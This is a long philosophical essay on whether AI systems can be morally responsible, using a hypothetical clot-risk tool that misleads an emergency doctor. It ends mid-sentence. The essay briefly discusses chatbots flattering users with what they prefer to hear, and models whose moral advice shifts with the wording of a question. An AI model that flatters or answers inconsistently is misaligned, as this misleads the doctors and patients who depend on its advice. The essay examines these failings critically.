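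Suppose a surgeon's insurer pays every claim and replaces any lost earnings, and her hospital never reveals who operated. If she operates drunk and the patient dies, she is exactly as blameworthy as a colleague without insurance, because the insurance only changes who pays. Defenders of the view will reply that insurance does not protect her from guilt, or from the contempt of the nurses who knew she was drunk. But if she felt no guilt and did not care what the nurses thought, most people would be angrier with her. If responsibility required something to lose, her indifference and her insurance would together excuse her, which is absurd.

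The tool's indifference need not be as damning as the surgeon's. On Strawson's account, we resent indifference in someone from whom we can demand regard. People who get angry with the surgeon assume she could have cared about her patient, which a fuse could not do. Her case suggests that responsibility may require an ability to care about others, but that an agent can be responsible without caring at the time or expecting any loss.

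The third case is a pensions adviser who earns a commission on one of the products he recommends. He has something to lose, and that is why his client should be suspicious. Similarly, if the doctor in the clot case had been terrified of lawsuits, she might have scanned every patient with a cough, exposing them to radiation to protect herself. Judges are expected to withdraw from cases in which they have a personal interest. An AI adviser with nothing to lose can look preferable, but the firm that built it has its own interests and may have designed it to serve them.

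Defenders of the view can reply that the adviser has the wrong sort of stake. A pilot who flies with her passengers will die if they do, so her interest in staying alive protects them, whereas the adviser profits from his client's mistake. This distinction is fair, but it means that a personal stake is useful only as a substitute for caring about the other person, and only while the two people's interests coincide. Roy can reply differently, because his claim is about whether there is a speaker behind the words, not whether the advice is good. The client can sensibly accuse the adviser of betraying him because the adviser is someone who gave his word.

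### Care for the person affected

The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers do not "give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, places the remark in his account of why ordinary language is hard for them. Haugeland thought the most profound difficulty was that computers have no sense of self, and so no sense that an experience could diminish or enlarge them. Another difficulty is that language often requires common sense. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", a reader needs it to see that the raincoat was wet and not the bathtub. Other texts require the reader to follow a whole situation, as in a joke where Khoja sees the moon at the bottom of a well and tries to pull it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock and comes loose, Khoja falls on his back, and he is proud to see the moon in the sky again.

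In the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland contrasts his approach with Searle's. Searle argued that the early language programs would have understood nothing even if they had worked beautifully, whereas Haugeland pointed out that they did not work and tried to explain why. His explanation is harder to defend now that language models can say what was wet and why Khoja was proud. If they do this without giving a damn, then understanding at that level does not require it. A model can explain Khoja's pride without having any, but it is still hard to see how anyone could take responsibility for a death while being unable to mind that it happened.

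Haugeland's remark is about what an experience does to the self, but the patient needs *his* life to matter to whoever decides. Véliz recently criticized chatbots for lacking this kind of concern. According to Harvard Gazette's *If you’re boring, it’s good to know that you’re being boring* (2026), she told an audience at Harvard that they "don't care about anything," will say whatever people prefer to hear, and only simulate empathy. A tool like that would be dangerous in a crowded emergency department, where a tired doctor might prefer to hear that she can send the patient home. But flattery results partly from how companies train their products. A firm could reward its tool for contradicting doctors who are wrong, and the tool would then flatter less without caring any more.

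Frank DeVita gives a more detailed argument in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* He thinks that making any high-stakes decision means combining its factual and moral sides. In medicine, the facts include the diagnosis, the test results and the patient's age, while the moral side concerns how people should treat each other and what they owe each other. DeVita imagines a hospital after a road pile-up, with too few staff for the number of injured. The physicians decide whom to treat first and keep revising the order as people get worse or new facts emerge. He thinks they can do this because they have learned about right and wrong through years of living with other people, and that a machine cannot have such experiences. He also doubts that anyone could put such a complex and changeable situation into a form that a computer can process.

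DeVita's main opponents are Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg, who propose a way to train AI to make moral judgments. To train a system to judge who should get a donated kidney, researchers would survey people about which features should count, such as medical compatibility and time on the waiting list, and which should not, such as race and religion. The researchers would then correct the answers for bias and train the system on them and on some general ethical rules. DeVita replies that the moral judgments in a data set may be wrong. Even with a perfect list of features, somebody would have to decide whether, say, a patient's general health outweighs her age, and reasonable people disagree about this. He adds that good decisions sometimes break the rules people followed before.

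These are real problems, but doctors have most of them too. A hospital committee must also decide how much age should count, and its members may have picked up mistaken views from those around them. The point about breaking rules and Véliz's example of the robot that must not make people cry both apply less clearly to language models. DeVita has some evidence that current models fail when it matters. He cites a case report about someone who was poisoned by sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, and lawsuits against its maker, OpenAI, over a suicide and a killing. He thinks these cases show that the models lack the emotional capacities needed to notice and respond to danger. However, caring people also miss signs of danger, and a system that cares about nothing might learn to catch them.

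If care mattered only because it made decisions more reliable, a sufficiently reliable machine would not need to care. DeVita can keep his conclusion only if he says that the patient is owed care as well as the right decision.

### Bearing the moral weight

Christine Susienka defends a claim of this kind in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). She argues that even if an AI system reached the same conclusions as human experts, a person sentenced to life in prison or denied insurance coverage for a life-saving treatment would still deserve a decision from someone who appreciates what it will mean for them. She draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of *recognition respect*, the respect we owe people simply because they are moral agents. She adds that the decision-maker should share the vulnerability of the person affected.

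Susienka holds that bearing the moral weight of a decision means endorsing it as one's own judgment about this particular person, aware of what it will do to them. A judge who reads out a sentence that an AI system has produced, without making the judgment her own, is only reporting it. Susienka distinguishes this from a responsibility gap. The judge clearly had the duty to decide but did not take it up, which is a problem even if nothing else has gone wrong.

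Suppose the 3% was right and the man had no clot. Susienka would say the doctor had still failed him if she had simply passed on the tool's answer. If she had read the reasons, thought about this man going home and decided the risk was worth taking, she would have borne the weight of the decision. The hospital's records might look the same in both cases. People mind learning that nobody thought about them, as when they receive a form letter after a death in the family, though some patients would say they care only about the result.

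Susienka also thinks that handing decisions to machines harms the people who do it. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who argued that democracies decay when citizens lose the sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the man in front of her may begin to wonder whether the law is just, and she has less occasion to wonder if a machine imposes it. This argument depends on how people behave when they work with machines, not on any claim about what goes on inside the machines.

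She also objects, less convincingly, that AI systems judge a person from data about other people, and says that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". But the doctor's own 10% came from other patients too, and ignoring it would have been reckless. A person can reasonably demand that the decision-maker check whether that person differs from the group in a relevant way, such as having just come off a long flight.

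Susienka considers the objection that AI agents can now take on responsibilities themselves. She accepts that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but sees no reason to expect that they will become capable of self-reflection or recognition. Even if they did, she doubts that we should pass our duties to agents who do not stand in the same relationships to one another as we do. She also considers the suggestion that a person could override the machine. She doubts that people would do so often, and cites Karen Yeung's warning that the supervisor may become a "moral crumple zone", there mainly to absorb the blame.

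The most difficult objection comes from people who would prefer an AI judge. A defendant whose community has suffered for generations from prejudiced judges may not feel much recognition when he faces another one. Susienka does not want to stop such people from choosing an AI judge, and she accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option in an imperfect world. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, with the public deciding which. This conclusion is fairly modest, because the right lets people insist on a human judge without forcing one on them, and it does not settle whether the machine would deserve blame.

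It is also uncertain how much work shared vulnerability does in the argument. The dying judge will never spend a day in prison, and a young doctor may never have the illness she treats. They share the other person's vulnerability only in the general sense that they too can be hurt and will die. Perhaps it would be enough to understand the other person's situation and care about it. Many religious believers accept the judgment of a God whom nothing can harm, and they do not think his mercy is worth less for that. (Christians who find comfort in the idea that God also suffered as a man may be closer to Susienka.)

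Recognition also involves standing. The defendant can ask the judge for her reasons and reproach her if they are bad, and she can do the same to him. This is still true when the judge is about to die, and it is also true of the insured surgeon and the adviser on commission. Standing therefore fits these cases better than loss to oneself does, and better than actual care, which the callous surgeon lacks. But it is unclear where standing comes from. If a community can confer it, as Fenoglio's account of commitment may allow, a hospital might some day confer it on a tool. If it requires an ability to care, whether a tool can have it depends again on what kind of mind the tool has.

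Susienka quotes a later essay by Sparrow, which offers another answer, that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life history of the person making it. If an old colleague had stopped the doctor in the corridor and said, "I sent a man like that home once," she would probably have ordered the scan, even if he was about to retire and had nothing more to lose. The tool could have given her better statistics about such patients, but that sentence would have been false if the tool had printed it.

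## The view that an AI system can be a responsible agent

Some philosophers think that a machine could be a moral agent, or even a responsible one, without feeling anything or having anything to lose. Their criteria are abilities, such as learning, judging options and responding to reasons. Engineers could in principle build these abilities and test for them, so on this view a system that isn't a responsible agent today might become one later.

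### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set three criteria for being an agent. An agent must be *interactive*, changing its state in response to its surroundings; *autonomous*, able to change its state without an outside stimulus; and *adaptable*, able to change the rules by which it changes state, as it does when it learns. They count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. Their criteria do not include free will or mental states, and they call their subject "mind-less morality".

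Floridi and Sanders imagine two carers, H and W, who monitor patients, choose treatments based on new information and revise their procedures when treatments fail. H kills a patient and W cures one. One is human and the other is a machine, but an observer who knows only these facts cannot tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

Floridi and Sanders think we cannot say whether something is an agent until we choose a *level of abstraction*, which is the set of features we observe in it. Their example is Menace, a machine made of matchboxes that learns noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to make a move, removes beads after a loss and adds some after a win. The learning is not visible in a single game, but someone who watches a whole tournament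 sees Menace change the way it plays, so at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who can look inside the boxes sees only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, and at that level Menace is not an agent.

The same thing happens with the tool in the clot case. If the doctor corrects it, it will probably answer differently for the rest of the conversation, so it looks adaptable to her. An engineer at the firm may see a program applying a fixed set of numbers to a longer and longer text. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this difference against Floridi and Sanders. It argues that if an agent is controlled by a table it cannot modify, the designer's view shows that it is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for what it does.

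The designer's view is useful for asking what the designer owes, but it may not settle what the machine is. A neuroscientist who knew the fixed rules by which a brain learns would see no adaptability in people either, yet people would still be moral agents. Floridi and Sanders can say that some levels suit a given purpose better than others, but they then need a reason to think the doctor's level is the right one for ethics.

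They also hold that an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible. By "accountable" they mean only that the agent is the source of a good or bad act, which is much less than accountability in Watson's sense. Oedipus tried hard not to kill his father and did it anyway. On their account he was the source of an evil for which he was not responsible, because responsibility also takes the right intentions. They compare artificial agents to search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives although the search is a game to them. (An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute rejects comparisons of this kind, on the ground that a dog has dispositions of its own before anyone trains it.)

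Floridi and Sanders concede that it would be ridiculous to blame a machine. They would modify a harmful agent, isolate it or delete it without a backup, much as antivirus software treats an infected file. They therefore disagree less than one might expect with Himma, who thinks that censure makes sense only for beings that can feel something like shame. Himma calls a being a moral agent only if it is fully accountable for its behaviour, while Floridi and Sanders use the term for something weaker.

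The weaker notion is useful for setting standards. Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on what we can observe, and people decide how far an agent may stray before it counts as bad. A hospital could decide that its tool may miss at most one clot in every thousand patients, and withdraw it if it misses more. But one death would not put the tool over that threshold, and the man's widow would not learn whether anyone had wronged him.

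### The company and the machine

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List (2021) makes the stronger claim that if it makes sense to hold a company responsible, it could make sense to hold an AI system responsible too. He takes an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, but the courts did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List argues that the company itself should have been held responsible.

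List first argues that companies really are agents. He defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and uses its representations to pursue those goals. Economists explain what companies do by treating them as agents in this sense. List thinks we have a provisional reason to believe that something has a property if we cannot explain its behaviour without ascribing that property to it.

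A company's judgments can also differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors agree that a ferry should sail only if the crew is large enough and someone has checked the doors. The first thinks both conditions hold, the second doubts that anyone checked the doors, and the third doubts that the crew is large enough. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the ferry sails, although two of the directors think it should stay in port. Results like this help explain why List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, denies that a group's responsibility always reduces to that of its members.

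List argues that an entity must be fit to be held responsible, so a responsibility gap is not enough reason to hold a machine responsible. A hurricane can cause a great deal of damage and leave nobody to blame, but the hurricane is still not responsible. List sets three conditions for being fit to be held responsible.

The first is *moral agency*, the ability to judge which of one's options are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgments. If the doctor asked the tool whether it is wrong to estimate the risk of a clot without asking about recent travel, it would probably answer yes and give good reasons. But it gave her an estimate of 3% without asking about travel. People also sometimes fail to act on their own judgments, so one lapse proves little. To find out whether the tool meets the condition, we would have to see whether its moral judgments regularly affect what it does,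 including when nobody has mentioned ethics.

The second condition is *knowledge*. The entity must have the information it needs to assess its options morally, or reasonable access to it. The record didn't mention the man's flight, but if the firm designed the tool to ask questions, it could have asked the doctor, so the gap in the record is a poor excuse. The tool would also need some grasp of how the doctor would use its estimate. An estimate used to decide whether to send a man home calls for more care than one for a textbook exercise, even if the number is the same.

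The third is *control* over which option it takes. The tool had some control over its figure but none over the discharge, since the doctor could have ignored the figure. It would have had less control over the figure if the firm had instructed it to print one number and ask no questions. An agent that had requested the blood test and issued the discharge itself would have had much more control.

If the tool met all three conditions, it would be responsible for giving careless advice, while the doctor would still be responsible for deciding to act on it. List thinks the people at the firm can also be responsible for what a system does, through their part in designing, authorising or operating it. In 2021 he thought existing systems did not meet the conditions. Language models have since become much better at producing moral judgments on request, but that is only part of what he requires.

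He proposes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take over responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. That seems right for the tool, since a hospital can compare the tool's estimates with what later happened to the patients without first finding out whether the tool is a moral agent.

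### What a company has that the tool lacks

An obvious reply to List is that companies are made of people. When someone asks a ferry company to justify itself, a person reads the letter and answers it, but if the hospital put the same question to the tool, there would be no person inside it to read the question. When a court fines the company, its owners mind losing the money, and some of the people who ran it may be troubled by what happened to the passengers.

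List considers part of this objection. He follows Pettit in calling an entity *conversable* if we can challenge it with moral reasons and it can respond with its own. He grants that a company may be conversable only because its members are, but argues that it matters only whether the company is conversable, and that a machine might be conversable through a different mechanism. Well-run companies have ethics committees for this purpose, and engineers could try to build something that serves the same purpose.

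This is a good answer about giving reasons, but it does not deal with guilt or loss. The ferry company shows that something can be responsible without any consciousness beyond that of its members, but not that something can be responsible with no consciousness in it at all. List might ask us to imagine the company replacing its staff one at a time with software, while its ethics committee keeps answering complaints as well as before, and to say when the company stops being responsible. But many people will think it stops when the last person who could feel ashamed is replaced, leaving only a bank account and some programs.

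Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä accept that groups and robots are alike but conclude that neither is morally responsible. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) relies on Mele's view that a person is not autonomous if someone else implanted her values by bypassing her ability to assess them. They argue that even a robot with every capacity of a moral agent would have got its values from engineers in a similar way.

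This objection faces a difficulty because nobody assesses their first values before acquiring them. A child learns that hitting is wrong long before she can evaluate the idea. The value seems to be hers because she can later question it, keep it or give it up. The tool can produce a criticism of its own caution, but if the firm has fixed its parameters, that criticism will not carry over to the next doctor's conversation. The objection is therefore strong against a tool like this one, but weaker against a system that could revise its values over time and keep the revisions.

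### A definition in symbols

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) tries to define responsibility precisely enough for a machine to use the definition itself. He covers only responsibility for outcomes. He assumes the control condition holds whenever the program is running correctly, which avoids most of the philosophical problems about free will. This leaves a causal condition and an epistemic one, which concerns the agent's beliefs.

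Let *A* be the agent's action, with *a* the option it took, and let *O* be the outcome, with *o* what happened. Pr stands for the agent's own probabilities before it acts, and [*A* ← *a*] means that we set the action to *a* and work out what follows. The agent is responsible for *O* = *o* if both of these conditions hold:

- **Causal condition:** *A* = *a* caused *O* = *o*.
- **Epistemic condition:** there was another option *a′* such that either
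  1. Pr(*O* = *o* | [*A* ← *a*]) > Pr(*O* = *o* | [*A* ← *a′*]), or
  2. these two probabilities are equal, and Pr(*A* = *a* causes *O* = *o*) > Pr(*A* = *a′* causes *O* = *o*).

For Beckers, an action causes an outcome if two conditions hold. First, a chain of steps must connect the action to the outcome, and each step must be a necessary part of some set of facts that is enough to bring about the next. Second, there must have been an alternative action that would not have caused the outcome along the same chain or part of it.

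The first part of the epistemic condition says that the agent believed it could have made the outcome less likely. The second part covers cases like a firing squad. If each of ten marksmen is sure that the others will shoot, none of them thinks he can make the prisoner's death less likely, so without the second part nobody would be responsible for it. But by not firing, each could have made it less likely that *he* caused the death, and Beckers thinks this is enough.

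The order of the two parts matters. In another of his examples, an assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that a second assassin will set off a bomb. If the first assassin flips his own switch, the explosion becomes certain, but the wiring lowers the chance that he will be the one who causes it from 60% to 40%. He is plainly responsible if the bomb goes off as a result, so lowering one's chance of causing an outcome cannot excuse making that outcome more likely.

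In the clot case, suppose that a missed clot always kills, that a scan always saves the patient, and that the doctor scans if the tool's answer is 15% but not if it is 3%. The answer was 3%, so she did not scan, and the clot and the lack of a scan together caused the man's death. He would have lived if the answer had been 15%, so the causal condition holds. If 3% was the tool's own probability for a clot, then Pr(death | [answer ← 3%]) = 0.03 and Pr(death | [answer ← 15%]) = 0. The first probability is higher, so the epistemic condition holds too, and the tool is responsible for the death. The doctor is responsible by the same reasoning, because she could have ordered the scan.

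Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which compares the action with the safest alternative. It is the difference in the probability of the outcome plus α times the difference in the probability of causing it, where α expresses how much causing matters. The second difference counts as zero if it is negative. The tool scores 0.03 + 0.03α, and so does the doctor if she accepted the 3%. If she had kept to her own estimate of 10% and sent him home anyway, her score would have been 0.10 + 0.10α, more than three times as high. That seems right, because she would have run a risk she thought was larger.

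But the definition oddly excuses some careless agents, because it depends on what they believed and not on what they should have believed. Suppose the tool had put the chance at 0% because it ignored the chart. By its own probabilities, no answer could have made the death more or less likely, so it would not be responsible at all. The same would be true of a consultant who felt sure that all was well without opening the file.

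It also discourages honest answers. Beckers suggests that designers might build AI systems to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. If the death were the only outcome that counted, a tool built this way would answer 15% for everyone, and the hospital would scan every patient with a cough. Beckers can reply that responsibility in his sense is weaker than blame, and that judging blame also requires considering the downsides of the alternatives. An agent could then be responsible for a death but not to blame for it, because 3% was a reasonable risk to take.

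The calculation also assumes that the 3% is the tool's own probability, which Keshet would deny. The definition shows what would follow if the tool had beliefs, which may be useful enough for a hospital that wants to trace how advice contributed to a death.

### Responding to reasons

Guidance control, as Fischer and Ravizza define it, requires the agent to respond to reasons, so it takes more than a comparison of probabilities. They set a lower standard for acting on reasons than for recognising them. Someone who sees that he should stop drinking but rarely does can still be responsible, provided he would stop for some sufficient reason.

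Tests of language models mostly concern whether they recognise reasons. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to people and to several models. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could depend on how the question was worded. A tool that answered "no" both when the doctor asked "Should I scan him?" and when the doctor asked "Should I send him home without a scan?" would not be following the reasons, which are the same in both cases.

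As with the contradictions about promises that Keshet mentions, people have a similar fault and newer models may do better. Still, the results suggest that a model that writes a good paragraph of moral reasoning might reach a different conclusion if someone asked the question differently. A hospital could easily check its own tool for this by asking each question in both forms.

Fischer and Ravizza's other requirement, that the process be the agent's own, is harder to test. They think a person makes the process her own by taking responsibility, which she normally does while growing up. She comes to see that her choices affect the world, and she accepts that others may fairly resent or thank her for them. These views of herself must also be appropriately based on evidence.

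Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants its models to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to take ownership of its behaviour and mistakes, to care about the consequences, and to try to learn from them as an ethically mature adult would, without excessive anxiety. The company also takes full responsibility for its own actions, and does not present Claude's ownership as a way of handing over that responsibility.

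A request of this kind does not show that a model has taken responsibility for anything. If the firm had rewarded the tool for printing "That was my mistake", the tool would print it whether or not the evidence supported it, and would not meet Fischer and Ravizza's last condition. Yet parents also teach children to say sorry before the children understand what it means, and many later mean it. Better evidence would be the tool finding its own errors without prompting, rejecting blame for errors it had not made, and taking more care with the next patient. The introspection experiments that Fenoglio reviews suggest that current models could not reliably find their own errors unprompted. Taking more care with the next patient would require a memory that many deployed systems lack.

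### What blaming a machine would be good for

Even if a machine met every condition for responsibility, we might still ask why we should blame it. Dane Gogoshin raises this question in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024) and asks what benefits praise and blame bring.

Altehenger and Menges (2024) think that blaming AI systems can serve many of the important functions of blaming people. They conclude that we have a good reason to extend the practice to AI systems, although other considerations might outweigh it.

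How good the reason is depends on which function of blame one has in mind. Blame often changes what the other person does next. If the widow told the tool what it had done, it might answer more carefully for the rest of that conversation, but a complaint to the firm would help other patients far more. Blame also lets people say publicly that a wrong occurred and that the victim mattered. The widow could do this by blaming the tool, if others believed she was serious. Blame can also lead to remorse and change the relationship between the two people. The widow might one day forgive the doctor, for example. It is hard to see what forgiving the tool would add to her decision to use it again, unless the tool had been sorry.

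Blame could be useful even when it is undeserved, as Wallace's point about blaming the innocent shows, so these functions cannot establish that the tool deserves it. They bear on the separate question of whether a hospital or a court should encourage people to treat the tool as blameworthy, which may have a serious drawback. Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that treating AI as a moral agent makes us forget that people with interests, often corporate ones, built it, and makes it easier for those people to avoid responsibility.

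List shares the worry and says that nobody should escape the consequences of a harmful act because "the algorithm did it". In principle, blaming the tool does not reduce the firm's blame. Two people who plan a robbery together are not each half as blameworthy as one person who plans it alone. Likewise, the firm could be fully to blame for a careless design even if the tool were to blame for a careless answer. In practice, though, the firm's lawyers could use the tool to deflect blame, and the widow has limited time to challenge them. If the firm told her that the tool had accepted responsibility, she would still need to find out who had decided that the tool need not ask patients about flights.

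## The view that machines take over uncertainty but cannot answer for errors

Between the man's arrival in the emergency department and his discharge, a doubt about him became something other people could act on. Sociologists of organisations have a theory of this step. Some conclude that an algorithm can perform it, and in that sense "take responsibility", although nobody can hold the algorithm to account if the result is wrong.

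### Passing on the conclusion

The theory starts with an observation in *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958) by the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon that people at work often draw a conclusion from their evidence and pass on only the conclusion. March and Simon called this *uncertainty absorption*. Whoever receives the conclusion has little chance of checking it, and so has to rely on the person who drew it.

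Suppose the doctor reads "3%" and writes "clot unlikely" in the notes. Working from those notes, a colleague writes to the man's family doctor that the hospital found no serious cause for his breathlessness. Neither of them has lied, but the family doctor doesn't know about the 3% risk. If the man rings her the next morning with pain in his calf, which can be a sign of a clot, she may tell him to rest.

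Organisations could hardly work if everyone had to re-examine the evidence for everything they were told. A hospital, for example, would struggle to discharge patients. People in organisations relied on each other's conclusions long before they had computers. *Organized Futures. On the Ambiguity of the Digital Absorption of Uncertainty* treats digitalisation as part of a long process in which organisations have tried to cope with uncertainty.

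### Before the decision and after it

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann used March and Simon's idea to define a decision's *responsibility* as the amount of uncertainty it absorbs. Richter and Groth (2026) explain his reasoning to managers in *Verantwortung und Verantwortlichkeit in Balance bringen* ("Balancing Responsibility and Accountability"). Because the future is open, the available information never shows beyond doubt which choice is best. A decision takes the place of the missing information, and people then carry on as if they knew more than they do.

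In this vocabulary, people assign *accountability* afterwards, when new information makes a decision look mistaken and they settle who has to answer for it. They may do so formally, through the powers attached to a job, or informally, by showing disapproval. They can also give someone credit, and perhaps a promotion, for a good decision. By contrast, a person takes responsibility, in Luhmann's sense, by deciding. But the two affect each other, because someone who expects to be blamed may avoid deciding.

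Richter and Groth describe six ways in which managers divide uncertainty and responsibility for errors when they delegate. A manager can hand over both, as when a business unit sets its own prices and has to cut its own costs if sales fall. She can also let her team decide but continue to answer for it to outsiders. The other four patterns work badly. Some managers make the decisions themselves and blame their staff for failures, which is how Richter and Groth think the Volkswagen emissions scandal might look from outside. Sometimes staff who have permission to decide do nothing, perhaps because they feel threatened. Sometimes so many people have to approve a decision that nobody can be blamed for it, but few important decisions get made. Some managers claim to delegate but correct every detail.

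### What happens when an algorithm joins in

In *Algorithmic responsibility without accountability*, Besio, Fedtke, Grothe-Hammer, Karafillidis and Pronzini (2025) apply Luhmann's distinction between responsibility and accountability to algorithms that work with large amounts of data. They observe that most research asks who should be accountable when an algorithmic decision turns out to be discriminatory, wrong or unfair, without clearly separating the two concepts. They argue that algorithms can take responsibility because they absorb uncertainty when organisations make decisions, but that people cannot hold them accountable for errors. Responsibility ends up divided between people and technology, and who is accountable becomes highly controversial. They think this can affect trust within an organisation and its capacity to innovate.

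In an earlier paper, *Die De-Organisation von Organisation?* ("The De-organisation of Organisation?"), Grothe-Hammer accepts that an algorithm never chooses anything, so it may seem strange to say that it contributes to a decision. An algorithm's output either follows from its input or comes from a random draw, much as Keshet says of language models. Learning changes which output follows from an input, but at any moment the algorithm does not choose between outputs.

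Grothe-Hammer answers that Luhmann sees a decision as a kind of communication, not an event in somebody's head. When a company announces that it is hiring candidate A, people understand that it could have hired B or C. Similarly, people who learn that they are not allowed to earn money from their YouTube videos will take this as a decision, even if software produced it. When people think someone has made a choice, they look for a person to attribute it to, and organisations sometimes find one who had hardly anything to do with it. Grothe-Hammer relies on how researchers and ordinary people talk about algorithms, but surveys such as Gabriel Abend's are a better way to find out what people think.

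This helps explain why organisations might like to give difficult questions to a machine. A junior doctor who fears an inquiry may put off a decision or ask three colleagues to approve it. Nobody will call the tool in the clot case to account, so it will give a figure whenever someone asks for one. For the same reason, a manager cannot blame the tool as she can blame her staff, so the blame is likely to fall on whoever signed the form. If doctors notice this, they may stop trusting the managers who installed the tool and resist the next one. That is one way the effects on trust and innovation could arise.

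### What the figure of 3% leaves out

The figure gives the man a small chance of having a clot but doesn't show how reliable that estimate is. Suppose it came from a count of patients like him. If 3 out of 100 had a clot, the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 0.6% and 8.5% (a 95% confidence interval). If 300 out of 10,000 had one, the range would be about 2.7% to 3.4%. The doctor would read "3%" in both cases, though a careful doctor might order a scan in the first case and not in the second. The figure also doesn't show that the record had no information about recent travel.

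The emergency doctor relied on the figure, and so did the family doctor, who never saw it. After the death, an inquiry will call the emergency doctor to account and probably ask why she didn't check whether the man had been on a flight. It may also ask the hospital's managers why they bought the tool. Nobody will ask the tool to explain itself, except perhaps to find out how it works.

However, by Luhmann's measure the tool took less responsibility than the doctor. It turned an inconclusive record into a probability, which she then used to decide to discharge the patient. If the tool had printed "no clot", it would have absorbed more uncertainty and so taken more responsibility. Likewise, a consultant who says "no clot" without opening the chart takes a great deal of responsibility in Luhmann's sense, although most people would call him irresponsible. Luhmann doesn't use the word as praise,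 and readers who don't know this can easily misread the claim that algorithms "can take responsibility".

The definition may also cover too much. A poster in the emergency department might tell doctors to send a patient home if he has fewer than two of five listed symptoms. Such a poster turns inconclusive information into a conclusion, but the committee that wrote it takes responsibility, and nobody would say that the poster does. Luhmann himself thought of technology as an arrangement in which one event reliably follows another, so that nobody has to decide or agree on anything once it is running.

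Besio and colleagues could answer that the committee considered the kinds of patient its poster covers, while nobody at the firm considered the step from this man's record to 3%. As Grothe-Hammer points out, even the programmers of a learning algorithm cannot look up the rules it has formed. This seems a good reason to treat the tool differently from the poster, but it shows only that no person took the step, not that the tool took responsibility for it.

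### Partners that need not think

Elena Esposito, a sociologist who also works with Luhmann's theory, explains how a machine could take part in such a process without understanding anything. In *Artificial Communication?*, Esposito (2017) compares the history of computing with the history of flight. People learned to fly when they stopped building machines that flapped their wings, and in her view algorithms became useful when programmers stopped trying to copy the human mind. Her example is translation programs that handle Chinese although neither they nor their programmers know the language. This may not describe the language models of 2026, but her main argument does not depend on it. She thinks sociologists should ask what users learn from a machine and what follows from that, instead of what goes on inside it.

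Luhmann's concept of communication makes this possible because it requires *double contingency*, not a shared thought. In double contingency, each side could act in more than one way and adjusts to what the other might do. Esposito thinks that with simpler machines the contingency is only virtual, because users meet their own unpredictability in a revised form. Algorithms that learn from the web go further because they draw on what huge numbers of people have written and clicked on, and they can produce information that was never in anyone's thoughts. Esposito leaves open whether exchanges with them are communication or need a new concept. Grothe-Hammer is more doubtful because he thinks communication needs at least two sources of indeterminacy, and an algorithm cannot be one, since everything it does is either fixed or random.

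In the clot case, the tool's paragraph of reasons may draw partly on what thousands of doctors wrote about other patients, but none of those doctors ever thought about this man. The doctor using the tool can still learn from the paragraph, object to it and get a reply. But if she had consulted a colleague, the inquiry could later have asked him what he was thinking when he said 3%, and there would have been an answer, even if he refused to give it. On Esposito's account, there need not be any such thought behind the tool's figure, so the inquiry might not find one even if everybody was honest and the firm had kept perfect records.

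### Risk and danger

Luhmann also distinguished *risk* from *danger*. A possible loss is a risk if people attribute it to one's own decision, and a danger if they attribute it to something outside. Before umbrellas existed, getting wet in the rain was a danger. Now it is a risk we take by leaving the umbrella at home, though if we bring it, we risk losing it. Unlike Knight's distinction, Luhmann's does not depend on whether anyone can measure the probability. It also does not depend on who bears the loss.

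For the man with the clot, the tool's error was a danger, because he had decided only to go to hospital. For the doctor, it was a risk, because she chose to accept the figure when she could have ordered a scan. Her case would be less clear if the hospital had required her to follow the tool, or if the firm had replaced the model overnight without telling her, because she could then reasonably say that the error came from outside her own decision. The hospital also took a risk by installing the tool, though its lawyers may argue that the error was a defect in another company's product.

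People can dispute such descriptions, and they have an interest in doing so. Suppose the man had signed a form on arrival that allowed the hospital to use AI in his care. His chance of dying would have been the same, but the hospital could say that he had taken a risk. Henkel and Åkerstrøm Andersen (2015), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on responsibility, describe something similar with certificates for financial services and ecological products. The certificates encourage people to trust a product, and if that trust is misplaced, the consumer gets the blame for trusting the wrong thing. A doctor who relied on a certified tool could be blamed in the same way.

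Luhmann noted that people once attributed good and bad outcomes to the goddess Fortuna, and so avoided responsibility for their own decisions. A hospital that says "the system got it wrong" may be using its software in much the same way, by treating a risk its managers took as a danger that happened to them.

### Whether responsibility arises at all

Åke Elden makes a more radical claim, that under automated optimisation responsibility never arises. This is most plausible when software acts without anyone reading a figure first. Suppose the hospital lets an agent order the scans and sets it to keep the total expected cost as low as possible. Let *p* be the patient's chance of a clot, *C* the cost of a scan and *L* the cost of a missed clot, and assume that a scan always prevents the loss. The agent then orders a scan if

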